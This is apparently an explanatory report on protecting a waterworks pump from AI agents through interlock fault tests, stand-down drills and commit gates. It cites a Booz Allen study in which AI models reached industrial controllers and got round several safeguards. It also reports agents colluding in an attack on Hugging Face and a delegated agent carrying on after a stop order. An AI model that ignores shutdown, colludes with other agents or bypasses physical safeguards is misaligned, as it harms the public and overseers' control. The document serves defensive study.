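Freezing the valve's signal would expose a weakness in the design. If a tester ties the switch's lever in the "shut" position and opens the valve, the two paired contacts still give opposite signals, as they do when the valve is shut, so the pump will start. The works can fix this by adding a second sensor of a different type on another part of the valve. It would never find the problem if it tested only for faults the designers had already dealt with.

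The effect of a fault can also depend on when it happens, so staff should cut the gate's power just before it marks a nonce as used, just after, and once the contact has closed. One approval must never produce two batches, no matter when the power is cut. Faults can also occur together. The 13 tests after the first can be paired in 78 ways, and a small utility will have to choose the pairs that one event could plausibly cause, such as a power cut that also stops the clock.

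The list is worth repeating after every program update, repair or bypass, since any of these can undo an earlier result. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency) gave similar advice to organizations that train and evaluate highly capable AI agents. They published ten voluntary practices for handling agents that depart from their instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies' examples of a "control incident" include an agent manipulating physical actuators in unauthorized ways. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should test their controls before using them, with both people and AI systems as attackers. They should also confirm that shutdown mechanisms and other containment layers work before restarting any agents. The agencies would use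 AI attackers only where an action outside the agreed scope couldn't harm a critical system, which rules out a waterworks that is supplying a town.

### Stand-down drills

Scripted tests cover only what the tester thought of, so an exercise with a real agent can reveal failures they miss. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organization tells its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer use its systems and have stopped all activity. The organization would have to pass the drill before giving the agents any access to real systems.

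The article speaks of making sure that an agent will obey, but its drill checks whether the order to stop also cuts off the agent's tools. That is a better test, because an agent may acknowledge an order and carry on, or may stop in a drill but not on another day. Neither matters much if the agent has lost its tools.

The proposal requires agents that work together to be tested together. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed how agents coordinated during OpenAI's tests in July. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

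Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, describes how a stop can appear to work but fail. An operator withdraws an AI system's authority to redirect shipments, and the main screen shows it as withdrawn, but a second agent that the system had delegated work to keeps sending changes through another service. The article therefore recommends that operators confirm the stop from independent records and show that they can keep essential work going without the AI.

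The waterworks could run its own drill while the agents have three actions pending: a proposal awaiting a signature, an approved command that has not yet reached the gate, and an instruction, stored in a second controller, to open the tank valve at a scheduled time. Staff would give the order to stop, then try each agent's passwords themselves. They would watch the pump and the valve until well past the scheduled time, and run the next batch by hand.

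The drill should also measure how long stopping takes. The Eurasia Review article describes a real case in which the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during an evaluation, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That was quick enough to contain the incident, but the dosing pump can finish a whole batch in an hour. A good result would show that staff can stop the agents they have now, but it wouldn't show that the commit gate refuses bad commands, because a drill begins after the agents are already at work.

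### Booz Allen's test plant

The consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton had AI models attack industrial equipment in a study published on 6 October 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The company built an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, with real controllers, operator screens, a motor and its drive, and a robotic arm. It divided the network into zones, as a working factory would. It then gave two unnamed advanced models the network's boundaries and general directions, but no engineering documents.

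The models achieved the objective in all eight scenarios. In one run, a model breached the outer perimeter and was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes later. In another scenario, a model moved the arm within minutes.

Some safeguards worked, at least for a while. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that firewalls, separated networks and security software on individual computers slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop. In one run, a local-control setting blocked a remote start of the motor. But the models often changed their method or found another route.

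The blocked motor is the result most similar to the waterworks case, where a local/remote switch can do the same job, but a single run is weak evidence. How effectively such a setting would stop a model that kept trying depends on whether it is wired into the remote circuit or only programmed. The refused stop command is more ambiguous because blocking a stop is dangerous for some machines.

People had to approve every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect. This requirement was a rule of the experiment that resembled a commit gate, and defeating it was not one of the objectives. The study therefore shows that AI models can reach and command ordinary industrial equipment quickly, but it doesn't measure how often they would get past a gate built to stop them.

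Booz Allen itself calls the findings preliminary. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* notes that the company chose both the objectives and the test plant, and that others would have to repeat the work to establish how widely the results apply. The consequences at a real site would also depend on its mechanical safeguards. Even so, a defence that relies on an attacker not understanding the plant looks weak, and the waterworks should assume that an agent can find every route to the pump that its own engineers know about.

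### The missing measurement

Published measurements cover parts of the scheme separately. Wu and colleagues, Das, and He and Yu tested authorization in software, with simulated targets or no targets. Moon and Varshney verified a program that controls no machinery. Engineers have decades of data on valves and interlocks, mostly from plants where no AI agent was trying to bypass them. None of this work tests a gate that requires both an approval for the exact command and a confirmed physical barrier, on a working actuator, while an agent tries to bypass the gate.

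Some public effort is going into testing the models themselves. The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built a platform where utilities can upload an AI model, attack it and compare its resistance to manipulation with that of other models, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. This could help the waterworks choose an agent that sends fewer bad commands, but it wouldn't show what happens to the bad commands the agent still sends.

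A laboratory like Booz Allen's could run the missing experiment with a pump, a tank and coloured water. The same agents would make the same number of attempts against four arrangements: no safeguards, the commit gate alone, the valve interlock alone, and both together. The experimenters would count how often each arrangement let coloured water leave the tank and how often it blocked a legitimate batch.

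The comparison would also show whether the two safeguards fail together under attack, which the reliability formulas can't predict. If one attempt in 20 defeated each safeguard alone, about one in 400 would defeat both if their failures were independent. A rate close to one in 20 would mean that the agents had found a single weakness that defeated both.
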